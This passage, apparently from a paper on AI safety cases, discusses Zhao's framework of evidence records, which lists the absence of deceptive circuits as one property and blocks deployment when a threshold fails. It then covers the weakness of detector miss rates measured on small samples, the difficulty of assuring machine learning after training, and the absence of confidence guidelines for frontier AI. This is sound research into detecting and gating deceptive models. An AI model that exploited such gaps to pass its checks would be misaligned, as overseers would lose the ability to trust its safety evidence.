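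Zhao's framework shows how such evidence could enter an automated safety case. Each record contains a property, a metric, a value, the evidence and the conditions. Zhao mentions the absence of deceptive circuits as one such property. Software blocks a deployment if a value fails a threshold. In one of Zhao's examples, a system that looks up documents before it answers counts as truthful only if its data passes a check and its search finds the right documents more than 90% of the time. A two-part guarantee would fit this format, with a rule that requires both an UNSAT answer and a detector miss rate below a threshold. But the rule would treat a miss rate measured on 100 labelled examples the same as one measured on 100,000, unless the record states a confidence bound and the rule uses it.

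Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) give a reason for caution about all such evidence. An assurance case should set out reasons for safety that engineers built into the design. For an existing system, somebody has to discover those reasons afterwards, and they note that this may be infeasible for machine learning, which lacks the structure that could provide them. Training a detector on a finished model is an attempt at this kind of discovery. Nobody designed the activations to represent "harmful request", so the case for the concept link has to come almost entirely from tests.

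Each developer still decides how much weight a safety case should give to such tests. The standard DO-178C specifies how much assurance work aircraft software requires at each level of risk, and cars have a similar standard, ISO 26262. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in the safety cases of frontier AI. They recommended writing some and having outside experts challenge each case before anyone relies on it.
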